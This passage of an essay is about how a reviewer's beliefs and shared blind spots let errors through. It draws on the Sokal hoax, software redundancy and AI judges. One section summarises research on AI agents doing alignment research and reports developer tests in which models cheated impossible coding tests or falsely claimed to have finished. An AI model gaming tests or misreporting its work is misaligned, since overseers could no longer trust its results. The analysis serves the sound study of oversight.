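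These figures help show how much the invented example may exaggerate. With Mahoney's miss rates, the congenial share of the ten errors would rise from 40 per cent to 64. With the orthopaedic trial's, it would rise only to 42, mainly because the reviewers missed so many errors of both kinds. To reach the 80 per cent, a reviewer must be very good at finding errors in general and much worse at finding congenial ones.

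### A hoax and its explanations

In *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies*, the physicist Alan Sokal describes how he tested the cultural studies journal *Social Text* in 1996. He wrote an article arguing that quantum gravity, a speculative theory of space and time at the smallest scales, has progressive political implications. He filled it with deliberate nonsense about physics and mathematics, and the journal published it. Sokal argues that the editors accepted the article because it sounded good and flattered their ideological preconceptions, and that they felt no need to examine the argument because they liked the conclusion. He also points out that they did not consult anyone who knew the physics.

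Robbins, one of the editors, partly agrees. *On Being Hoaxed* concedes that the editors should have shown the article to a physicist instead of letting it pass as one physicist's awkward but "politically convenient" opinion. In a reply carried by Times Higher Education, the editors also said that their journal was not peer-reviewed and depended on authors' good faith.

Others thought the politics mattered less. Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996) prints several of their letters. The philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel argued that only complete incompetence in science, mathematics and philosophy could explain the decision, which would make the cause a blind spot. Evelyn Fox Keller, a historian of science, suggested that the editors might have been so eager to count a physicist as one of their own that they published something they found "hokey", which would make the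 cause an interest. Franco Moretti, a literary scholar, thought the editors wanted the article because its author said their field was interesting.

All of these explanations predict that the editors would accept the article, so we can't tell from its acceptance which one is right. Sokal calls the experiment "admittedly uncontrolled". He would have needed to submit an equally absurd article with the opposite politics to test whether the politics made the difference, and the same article under the name of someone with no post in physics to test whether his credentials did. If the editors had accepted all three, ignorance of physics would have been the best explanation.

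A single acceptance is also weak evidence of how often journals accept such articles. A journal that accepted one in 20 would still have a 5 per cent chance of publishing the only one it was sent. An editor can also be right to accept an article its author doesn't believe. In *Sokal's Hoax*, the physicist Steven Weinberg imagines a trade union's economist who sends a conservative magazine arguments against raising the minimum wage that he considers false. The magazine might publish them, and they might still be good arguments. Sokal would reply that his article contained no logical sequence of thought that could convince an editor.

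The hoax does show that several people can all miss nonsense that fits their beliefs, since a group of editors ran the journal. Mahoney's study is much better evidence that the fit itself makes a difference, because he changed the results and kept the methods the same.

### Harsh experts and distrustful readers

Anyone who has submitted work to a specialist may find the argument implausible. Specialists know how studies in their field go wrong, and a sloppy argument for their own view can embarrass them. This objection is right about blind spots, since a statistician would have caught the press officer's mistake and a physicist would have caught the errors in Sokal's paper.

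It is less convincing about beliefs. Mahoney's referees were specialists reading about a dispute in their own field. They rejected the papers with ambiguous results however the author interpreted them, and even the paper whose results matched their views scored only 3.2 out of 6 for its overall recommendation. But they were harsher still when the results contradicted their views. Expertise may widen the gap, because an expert can think of more objections to an unwelcome claim, and someone who has published on curfews for ten years has more to lose from a contrary finding than a clerk does. Mahoney didn't test laypeople, so his study can't establish whether experts are more even-handed than others, but it does show that these referees were biased despite being strict.

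A different objection is that many people distrust AI output, and so may check it more strictly than a referee checks a colleague's paper. If distrust makes a reviewer check more, it will reduce the number of errors, but its effect on the slant depends on which claims get the extra checking. If it halves the miss rate for congenial errors in the ten-error example, from 60 to 30 per cent, and leaves the rate for uncongenial ones at 10 per cent, then 1.8 errors survive, and 67 per cent of them are congenial. The share would return to 40 per cent only if distrust made her check welcome claims as strictly as unwelcome ones.

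General distrust of a machine gives a reviewer only a weak reason to doubt a statement she already believes. A suspicious reviewer may well delete the statements she dislikes first, including sound ones, and take each deletion as proof that she is being vigilant. Warnings don't reliably prevent this kind of error either. Recchia and colleagues told participants that a model was usually but not always right, and the participants still became more confident in its wrong answers after researching them online. Distrust would help the policy officer, who approves drafts because the tool is usually right, more than the councillor, who would have believed the same figure if she had read it in a newspaper.

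## The case for several reviewers of varied backgrounds

Reviewers of varied backgrounds can each catch errors the others let through. Unlike the councillor, a youth worker who has campaigned against curfews for years would ask how arrests could fall by 20 points. He would accept an invented claim that curfews push teenagers into more dangerous places, but the councillor would query it at once.

### Two reviewers and ten errors

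The reviewer in the earlier ten-error example left 3 errors in the draft, because she missed 60 per cent of the 4 that matched her beliefs and 10 per cent of the other 6. Suppose a second person reads the same draft separately, and an error survives only if both miss it. Suppose also that, within each kind of error, one reviewer missing an error does not change the other's chance of missing it.

A like-minded colleague has the same miss rates as she does. Both miss an error that favours curfews with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and any other error with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. On average, 4 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.01 = 1.5 errors remain, half as many as when she reviews alone, but 96 per cent of them favour curfews.

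The youth worker has the opposite leaning. He misses 10 per cent of the 4 errors that favour curfews and 60 per cent of the other 6, which suit his view. Every error now has a 0.6 × 0.1 = 6 per cent chance of getting past both reviewers, so on average 0.6 errors survive. Alone, he would leave 4 errors, one more than the colleague would, but a pair that includes him leaves fewer than half as many as a pair that includes the colleague. A pair that includes a clerk with no opinion, who misses 30 per cent of all errors, falls between the two.

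| Second reviewer | Miss rate alone | Errors the pair leaves | Share favouring curfews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded colleague | 30% | 1.5 | 96% |
| Clerk with no opinion | 30% | 0.9 | 80% |
| Youth worker | 40% | 0.6 | 40% |

The clerk removes errors but doesn't change the slant left by the first reviewer. Only the youth worker restores the draft's original mix.

It is tempting to predict these results by multiplying the average miss rates. That works for the clerk (0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of ten errors), but it gives 0.9 instead of 1.5 for the colleague and 1.2 instead of 0.6 for the youth worker. To see what is missing, write m₁(x) and m₂(x) for the chances that the two reviewers miss a particular error x, and M₁ and M₂ for their averages over all the errors. Each chance is the average plus a deviation, so m₁(x) = M₁ + d₁(x), and likewise for the second reviewer. Both miss x with probability

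m₁(x)m₂(x) = M₁M₂ + M₁d₂(x) + M₂d₁(x) + d₁(x)d₂(x).

Averaged over all the errors, the two middle terms vanish, because deviations from an average cancel out. What remains is

P(both miss) = M₁M₂ + average of d₁(x)d₂(x).

Statisticians call the last term the covariance. It is positive when the same errors are hard for both reviewers and negative when the errors that are hard for one are easy for the other. The first reviewer's deviations are +0.3 on the 4 errors and −0.2 on the 6. Her like-minded colleague has the same deviations, so their covariance is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = +0.06, and 0.09 + 0.06 gives 15 per cent. The youth worker's deviations are −0.3 and +0.2, so the covariance with the first reviewer is −0.06, and 0.12 − 0.06 gives 6 per cent.

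### Where the formula comes from

Engineers can protect software that must not fail, such as flight control, by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the computer take the majority answer. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that even if the teams never communicate, their programs will fail together more often than independent programs would, unless every input is equally difficult. They compare this to tossing two similar coins, each of which lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If someone picks one condition at random for both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26 per cent of the time, rather than the 25 per cent expected if the results were independent.

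For programs drawn from one population of programmers, the extra term is the variance of the difficulty, which can never be negative. The same is true for reviewers drawn from one like-minded office. The effect can be large. In a hypothetical case where an average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that a majority vote would need 17 programs to get its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if the programs failed independently.

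Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, modelled teams that use different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative, so a pair of versions can in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of the field, saw no way at the time to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, but thought it reasonable to expect that different methods would at least overlap less than identical ones.

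The review also describes the best-known test, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who collected 27 separately written versions of a program and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. But groups of three voting by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, though some groups did considerably worse than some single versions. Because the test used programs, only the arithmetic and the warning against assuming independence apply to human reviewers.

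The formula also shows how much ability it is worth giving up for variety. If the youth worker missed all 6 errors that suit him but fewer than 37.5 per cent of the other 4, he would still be a better partner than the like-minded colleague, even though his average miss rate could be almost 75 per cent. But a clerk who missed 60 per cent of everything would leave 1.8 errors and be a worse partner than the colleague. A second reviewer has to be good at catching the errors that the first one passes, and a different background doesn't guarantee that. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about software, where a method very different from the first can still fail too often to be worth adding.

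The calculation makes the like-minded pair look better than it is, because it treats the councillor's 60 per cent as chance, as if she might catch an error one day that she had passed the day before. If she always passes claims that cite a certain professor, and her colleague admires the same professor, he will catch none of those. In the worst case, he misses exactly the errors she misses, and the pair leaves 3 errors, as she did alone.

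### What a whole office cannot see

Enough like-minded readers can overcome a shared bias if they miss errors independently. If each misses an error that suits their views 60 per cent of the time, the chance that five all miss it is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. Adding readers does not help when every one of them is certain to miss the error. A hundred press officers who think that "per cent" and "percentage points" mean the same will all approve a sentence that confuses the two, while one statistician who catches 90 per cent of such mistakes would probably correct it.

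The press office could look up the two terms, but an assumption that nobody has stated is harder to notice. The philosopher Helen Longino made this problem central to her account of science in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and restated the argument in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996). She argues that observations bear on a hypothesis only given background assumptions, because the two usually describe different things. For example, the data may be correlations while the hypothesis is about causes. The office's unspoken belief that arrests measure crime is an assumption of this kind, since without it a fall in arrests would not support the claim that curfews prevent crime.

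Longino's remedy is criticism from people with other points of view, so that no set of assumptions "dominates simply by virtue of its commonality or invisibility". She sets four conditions for this to work. The community must have recognised forums for criticism, and it must change its beliefs in response instead of merely tolerating dissent. Critics and the people they criticise must share some standards they can appeal to. Intellectual authority must be equal enough that a consensus does not simply reflect who has power, though she adds that this does not give everyone an equal say on every matter regardless of training.

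These conditions matter because the arithmetic counts an error as caught if either person flags it. In a real office, the councillor may outrank the youth worker and overrule him. If she accepts only the flags she agrees with, about as many errors that suit her views will remain as if she had reviewed alone.

Longino also wants reviewers to talk to each other, but the formula works best if they don't, because one reviewer's remark can lead another to miss an error. Aircraft makers have faced a similar choice. Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus used separately written software on several of its aircraft, while Boeing decided against it for the 777. Boeing regarded communication between software and system engineers as an important defence against errors in the requirements, and keeping teams apart would have restricted it. Reviewers can get some of the benefits of both independence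 and discussion by marking up the draft separately and discussing their marks afterwards.

Some philosophers doubt that the remedy fits the problem. In *Claiming to Know*, McCarthy (2001) endorses Jon Levisohn's objection that members of a community are likely to share background assumptions, so none of them will be able to point those assumptions out. McCarthy also thinks the account puts too much weight on the quality of the community and too little on whether its theories are true. She would welcome dissenters because they care about evidence, not for the sake of diversity, so she would not extend the same welcome to a critic who argues from divine revelation.

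McCarthy is right that variety is only a means. A youth worker who struck out every sentence he disliked would be no use to the council, whatever his background. Levisohn's objection is a reason to recruit from outside, and Longino's fourth condition already requires all relevant perspectives. The objection is much harder to answer when the whole society holds the assumption, because then the council can't recruit anyone who doesn't share it.

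### The theorem about diverse problem-solvers

Advocates of varied groups often claim to have mathematical proof. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, reported that a randomly selected team can beat a team of the best individual performers. The intuition is that the best performers tend to be alike. Page later wrote that the claim was as true as 1 + 1 = 2.

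The theorem concerns a finite set of possible solutions, one of which is best. A "problem-solver" is a fixed rule that takes a starting solution and returns one at least as good, and applying the same rule again changes nothing. A group works as a relay, with each member starting where the last one stopped. The theorem then assumes that:

- no single solver reaches the best solution from every starting point;
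- for every solution except the best one, at least one solver moves away from it;
- one solver has a higher average score than all the others.

It concludes that, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N such that a group of N₁ randomly drawn solvers does better than a group of the N₁ best solvers from a random draw of N.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), replied that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It fails if two solutions can be equally good, because the solvers may then move the group back and forth between those two without getting closer to the best one. Ruling out ties fixes this. To show that the corrected theorem is trivial, she imagines picking from six solvers by rolling a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly pick every solver at least once, and by assumption all six together always find the best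 solution. The best 50 of 10,000 rolls will almost certainly all be the top solver, who by assumption sometimes fails and gains nothing from copies. The random group therefore wins, but it contains the top solver plus everyone else, and employers don't have to choose between a mixed team and 50 copies of one person.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which ten randomly chosen solvers beat the ten best. Thompson reproduced that result, but when she built groups to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She attributes Hong and Page's result to randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve a search. Reijula and Kuorikoski, who replicated the work in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, are more open to the idea that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but they think these models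 provide no reliable evidence of whether or when it does.

The argument for varied reviewers does not depend on the theorem. Page says in *Making the Difference* that gains in problem-solving come from combining people's tools, so that one person improves on what another has found. He says they do not come from a portfolio effect, where one holding's gains offset another's losses. Two people who check the same draft separately are closer to a portfolio, since having both helps as long as they miss different errors.

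The theorem also can't show that a varied group has no shared blind spot, because its second condition assumes this. The condition is that someone can always move on from a solution that has stopped everyone else, which means no flaw is invisible to the whole group. Anyone who thinks reviewers share their errors too widely would reject that condition.

### Which differences matter

The University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explains that by diversity Hong and Page meant differences in how people represent a problem and try to solve it, not mainly differences in age, sex or ethnicity. Similarly, the covariance between two reviewers depends on which errors each of them misses, so a difference in background matters only as far as it changes which errors they miss.

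Opposed beliefs can make the covariance negative, but only for errors that bear on the dispute. The councillor and the youth worker would each catch errors about curfews that the other is inclined to accept, but both might assume that police records are complete. Opposed interests work in a similar way. The owner of a late-night cinema may have no view about youth crime and still scrutinise a summary that favours curfews. He also has a reason to raise objections he doesn't believe in.

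Choosing reviewers from different disciplines is the surest way to catch errors that a reviewer would miss for lack of knowledge. Littlewood and colleagues say that models like theirs justify having people with different expertise review software requirements. On the curfew draft, a statistician would notice the percentages and a criminologist would ask about the arrests, whatever their views on curfews. Mixing disciplines does less to correct blind spots that come from beliefs if, say, most criminologists lean the same way.

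Demographic variety helps when people's circumstances have shown them something that others overlook. A reviewer whom the police once sent home for being out at nine in the evening might be the first to ask what officers record as an arrest. But demographics don't reliably predict what a reviewer will notice. Longino describes how feminist scientists discredited research that claimed biological causes for differences between the sexes, by finding faulty designs and improper statistics. Her examples include Ruth Bleier and Anne Fausto-Sterling, but also a man, Richard Lewontin. They all had a reason to scrutinize that research and the training to find its flaws. A council that picked reviewers by age and sex alone might end up with five people who studied the same subject at the same university.

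An office can also vary its reviewers' methods without asking about anyone's politics. One person reads the draft for sense, another recalculates every figure without reading the prose, and a third starts from the cited studies and writes down what they found before opening the draft. Aircraft designers similarly fit instruments that measure speed or altitude by different physical principles. The councillor might accept the 20-point fall while reading, but if her only task was to calculate what remains after 5 per cent falls by 20 points, she would get minus 15 and could hardly miss the error. The method has to suit the error, though, and recalculating figures won't reveal that the seaside town emptied in October.

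These judgements are guesses until somebody measures how far the reviewers miss the same errors. The council could plant 20 errors in an old draft, give it to six candidates and record which errors each one misses. It might then pair the best scorer with someone who caught the errors that person missed, rather than with the second-best scorer. Twenty errors would give only a rough estimate, and people who know they are taking a test probably read more carefully than they do in routine work.

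### Whose flag counts

The examples so far have assumed that a single flag is enough to stop an error. An office could instead act only when a majority flags a statement, or only when people from opposed groups both flag it. A varied panel of five might have two people who share the councillor's leaning, two who share the youth worker's, and the clerk who misses 30 per cent of errors of every kind. A uniform panel would have five people who share the councillor's leaning. The draft still contains 10 errors and 40 sound statements, and each reviewer independently flags 10 per cent of the sound ones.

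| When the office acts | Errors left, like-minded five | Errors left, varied five | Sound statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone flags it | 0.3 | 0.01 | 16.4 |
| At least three flag it | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Both camps flag it | – | 3.7 | 1.4 |

The result in the first row depends on everyone's misses being independent within each kind of error, so a real panel will probably miss more than one error in a thousand.

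Acting on any reviewer's flag catches the most errors but also produces the most false alarms. The chance that none of the five flags a given sound statement is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so together they wrongly flag 41 per cent. That is about 16 of the 40 sound statements, whereas one reviewer would have flagged 4. If the office spends ten minutes looking up each one, the false alarms take nearly three hours instead of 40 minutes. If it deletes everything flagged, it loses two-fifths of its sound material.

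Reviewers with opposite leanings also raise somewhat more false alarms than like-minded ones, because they object to different things. In the earlier example, a reviewer flagged 5 per cent of the sound statements she welcomed and 25 per cent of those she didn't. Two reviewers like her would together flag 10.7 of the 40 sound statements, most of them unwelcome to both, while two with opposite leanings would flag 11.5, split evenly between the two sides.

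A majority vote nearly eliminates false alarms, but it can make a shared bias worse. If five reviewers share a bias and each misses an error that fits it 60 per cent of the time, at least three of them miss it 68 per cent of the time, so the panel does worse on these errors than a single member would. Eckhardt and Lee found that, likewise, adding programs makes a vote among them less reliable on inputs where more than half of the population of programs fails. They also constructed a case where seven programs did better than any smaller or larger number.

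Variety can even make majority voting catch fewer errors. Suppose three of the ten errors are hard. Ann misses the first and second, Ben the second and third, and Carla the first and third. Two of the three reviewers miss each hard error, so a majority vote passes all three. Three reviewers exactly like Ann would have passed only two. Littlewood and colleagues note that this can happen whenever two out of three must be right. If one flag is enough, Ann, Ben and Carla together catch every error. For cases where one success is enough, Littlewood and Miller show that, other things being equal, five places are best spread as evenly as possible over the available methods. With three methods, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one.

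In the table, requiring flags from both camps leaves more errors than the first reviewer did alone, because an error that favours curfews survives whenever neither of the two people who favour them notices it. But the rule helps protect sound statements from a bloc of like-minded reviewers. Suppose four of the five reviewers want a curfew and each flags 80 per cent of the sound statements against it, while the lone opponent flags only 5 per cent of them. A majority vote would remove 83 per cent of those statements, and a rule requiring both camps would remove 5 per cent. The rule is therefore better suited to deciding which objections to publish than to finding errors. X's Community Notes, which attaches users' corrections to posts, uses a rule of this kind. If both camps must instead approve a text before it is published, either can stop it, which amounts to acting on any flag.

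When reviewers check a draft, any flag should prompt someone to open the study or redo the sum, but a flag alone shouldn't be enough to delete anything. This works as long as there is something to look up. If the youth worker objects that the whole summary is too rosy, the office again has to decide whose opinion counts.

### A rule that asks for two people

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act already requires a second reviewer for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

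The rule does not yet apply. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, set later dates for the duties on high-risk systems. The date for biometric systems is 2 December 2027, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *EU AI Act Omnibus*. The law firm Kennedys noted in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that the timing changes, as first proposed, did not change the content of Articles 9 to 15.

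Requiring both people to confirm the match is the right rule for catching errors, because either can stop it. The word "separately" guards against one officer copying the other. But the Act requires only that there be two people and that they be competent, so two officers from the same unit with the same training would satisfy it. If each wrongly confirms 10 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, 1 per cent get past both. If those 10 per cent are lookalikes close enough to fool anyone who compares the two pictures, all 10 per cent get past both. An agency could catch more errors with the same two people if one compared the faces and the other, without seeing the pictures, checked whether the person could have been there that day.

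## The view that errors are shared too widely for varied reviewers to suffice

If a lookalike would fool anyone who compares the two pictures, a third officer from another agency won't help. People who hold the third position think many of the worst errors in AI output are of this kind. They accept that the youth worker catches errors the councillor lets through, but they worry about the errors that both of them, and everyone else the council could ask, would miss.

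Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the luminiferous aether. If a journal had sent a paper that assumed the aether existed to five referees from rival schools, probably none would have objected. Physicists changed their minds only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905.

### Research that people judge badly

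Bowkis and colleagues at AISI, who give the aether as an example, apply this worry to a plan for AI agents to do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Under the plan, each generation of agents helps researchers study the next and produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agents are not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of their own). If the risk looks low, the developer deploys them. Bowkis and colleagues set aside deliberate sabotage by the agents and argue that, even without it, the agents could produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong.

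Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria for success. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well. For example, they can tell whether a picture contains a bus even if they can't define exactly what counts as one. The danger lies in fuzzy tasks that people consistently judge badly, which Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise.

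One such task is deciding what an experiment shows about safety. Researchers can't test a possibly dangerous model by putting it in a position to do serious harm, so they test something else, such as whether it answers questions honestly. Someone then has to judge how well the results predict its behaviour when it could do serious harm.

An assessor can also go wrong when adding up the evidence. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the next model is safe as if it is not. Starting from even odds, ten independent results would raise the odds of safety to 1,024 to 1 (2¹⁰ to 1). If all ten papers use one method that was bound to give them the same answer, they count as only one result, and the odds are 2 to 1. An assessor who missed the connection would be far too confident, even if none of the papers contained a mistake.

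Bowkis and colleagues trace such connections to three sources. Agents share training data, training processes and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Human researchers share biases. Research also relies on the same assumptions and methods, whoever carries it out. Choosing varied reviewers reduces only the biases that human researchers share. If every available test of honesty has the same flaw, a reviewer with a different background will still be reading results from a flawed test.

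Most fields recover from poor judgement because later experiments expose it. Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment research can't count on this, because people could act on a wrong assessment and release a dangerous system before anyone noticed the mistake. A council, by contrast, can repeal a curfew that doesn't work. The argument is therefore strongest where a decision is hard to reverse.

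### Why an AI's errors may be harder to spot than a person's

Human researchers also make errors that their colleagues can't see. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect reviewers to do even worse with research by AI agents:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves those they don't.
- Agents make "alien mistakes", which no person would make and which reviewers therefore don't look for.
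- Agents with the same weights and data produce research whose errors are more alike than those of separate human researchers.
- Agents can produce so much research that nobody can trace which findings depend on which.
- Some of their arguments may be impossible for people to follow.

These are mostly predictions, though the paper cites developers' tests in which models already produced misleading work. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported having finished in 29 per cent of samples. But the developers could count these cases because they had caught them, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

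The reasons about approval and alien mistakes support different conclusions about how easily people can recognize errors. Training on approval leaves errors that seem right to people, often because people believe them too. An alien mistake, however, can look absurd once someone points it out. The paper's example is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which lets the model under test know it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, and anyone could fix it in seconds.

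They also need different remedies. If the raters who trained a model came from many backgrounds, the training has already removed many of the errors a varied panel would catch, so the council's panel would add less than its variety suggests. Reviewers of every background miss alien mistakes because none of them thinks to look for them, so a checklist of typical machine mistakes would probably help more than another point of view.

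Both reasons can apply to one model. Training can remove the alien mistakes that raters happen to notice and leave the others. But the two reasons suggest different results when people and models answer the same questions. Models should fail on the questions that people fail on if they have mostly absorbed human misconceptions, whereas their failures should have little relation to people's if their mistakes are mostly alien.

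### How many judges a panel is worth

Statisticians can express the cost of shared errors as an effective number of independent judges. The average of n independent judgements, each with variance s², has variance s²/n. If every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the average is (s²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Setting this equal to s²/n_eff, the variance that n_eff independent judges would produce, gives

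n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent judges, and twenty count as about 1.9. As the number of judges grows, this count approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so at 0.5 it never exceeds 2.

The correlation is the covariance from the last section, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. For the councillor and her like-minded colleague it is 0.29, so the pair counts as about 1.6 judges. For her and the youth worker it is −0.27, so the pair counts as about 2.7. A panel of five or more can't average a correlation that low, because its members can't all be one another's opposites. The lowest possible average correlation among n judges is −1/(n − 1), which is −0.25 for five judges and −0.01 for 101.

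To measure how much two judges share, it isn't enough to count how often they agree. Judges who are usually right will usually agree, even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which other researchers devised to compare image-recognition programs with people. It is

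k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the share of items on which the judges are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance.

Suppose two judges are each right on 90 of 100 items, and on 90 items they are both right or both wrong. By chance they would match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of items, so k = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Each judge is wrong on five of the 10 items where they differ. Each made ten errors in total, so they share the other five, whereas independent judges would share one on average. When two judges have the same accuracy, k equals the correlation between their errors, so this pair counts as about 1.4 independent judges.

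Error consistency counts two judges as agreeing even when they give different wrong answers. Goel and colleagues therefore developed a version for multiple-choice questions that counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

### Models checking models

The cheapest way to add a reviewer is to ask another model, perhaps one from a different company in the hope that it makes different mistakes. Goel and colleagues gave nine models the exam answers of 39 others to mark without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for each model's accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct, compared with 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small model had scored lower on the multiple-choice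 version of the questions, with 41 per cent to Llama's 51.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) explain that a model used as a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself, so it overrates models weaker than itself. They also found that, in one set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance.

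Models' errors seem to become more alike as the models improve. Goel and colleagues found this pattern when they sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, and the researchers couldn't establish its cause. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more errors, even after accounting for who developed them.

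In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. With that correlation, no panel, however large, could be equivalent to more than 2.6. A majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. Each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

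Ambiguity can't explain much of this result. Some of the items are ambiguous, so a model may have read the sentence differently from most people, but the nine still counted as only 2.7 judges on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models. Each judge had to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs where the researchers already knew which was better:

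| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Those six and the five small models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

At 92 per cent accuracy, a correlation of 0.56 means that two of the three leading judges share about 60 per cent of their errors. The panel with the lowest effective number still had the most accurate majority vote, because its members made few errors. Hossain and colleagues stress that the effective number measures how much independent information a panel holds and doesn't predict how often its vote will be right.

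### Whether people share the models' errors

The council can also ask people, who might share fewer errors with the model than another model would. But people can make the same errors without ever meeting, as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's 1986 test did. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) expect something similar in medicine, where the doctor and the model may both get an ambiguous case wrong, for different reasons.

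Doctors and other diagnosticians also lose much of the benefit of combining their judgments because their errors overlap. *Tool and Trainer?*, a 2025 experiment on cancer diagnosis, found that individuals working without AI were right 67.8 per cent of the time. When the researchers combined their answers into committees, majority votes were right 70.5 per cent of the time. Independent errors would have raised accuracy to an expected 75.6 per cent, so the committees achieved only about a third of the possible gain.

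People still appear to share fewer errors than models do. Kohli estimated that ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, roughly twice the figure for the nine models. But this estimate overstates people's independence, because the correct answer to each item was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so a mistake that most people make would count as the right answer. The study could therefore detect errors shared by a minority of people, but not the errors shared by most people that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

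*Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) compared 18 models with 40 people using the Q-statistic, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 at most. It averaged 0.39 in groups of people, 0.86 in groups of models and 0.55 in mixed groups. The Q-statistic gives higher values than error consistency does, and the two judges who shared half their errors would score 0.89 on it. Amoei and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2025 study in which Zöller and colleagues gave doctors and models the same 2,133 written medical cases. Doctors' errors differed from models' errors more than different models' errors differed from each other.

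How far people and models fail on the same questions depends on the task:

- On everyday reasoning problems, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* found close similarity item by item. People's errors were too consistent for inattention or guessing to explain them fully, and the various models made much the same errors as one another.
- *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) also found that models' errors fall into categories in human-like proportions, although the order of the problems affected people more.
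- In a newspaper word puzzle, the correlation between how hard people found a word and how often models missed it was only 0.28 to 0.42, according to *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025).

At least on these tasks, models' mistakes overlap too much with people's to be mostly unlike human mistakes, though not enough for models to be copies of their human reviewers. None of these tasks resembles the research Bowkis and colleagues have in mind.

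A model may also predict poorly where people need help. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) tested whether models could predict which exam questions students would find hard. The models' predictions agreed more with one another than with the students' results, and newer models were not reliably better. If an office asked a model to mark the passages that its reviewers were likely to misjudge, the model could therefore mark the wrong ones.

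Most of these comparisons involve people and models that answered separately, whereas a reviewer reads the model's answer first. Seeing another's answer can make errors more alike. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which the model gave every diagnosis on the doctor's list in 48 per cent of cases when it answered second, and in 3 per cent when it answered first. But this doesn't always happen. In *Tool and Trainer?*, people who had an AI tool's help while diagnosing scored 25.7 on a measure of common errors, compared with 47.1 for people without it.

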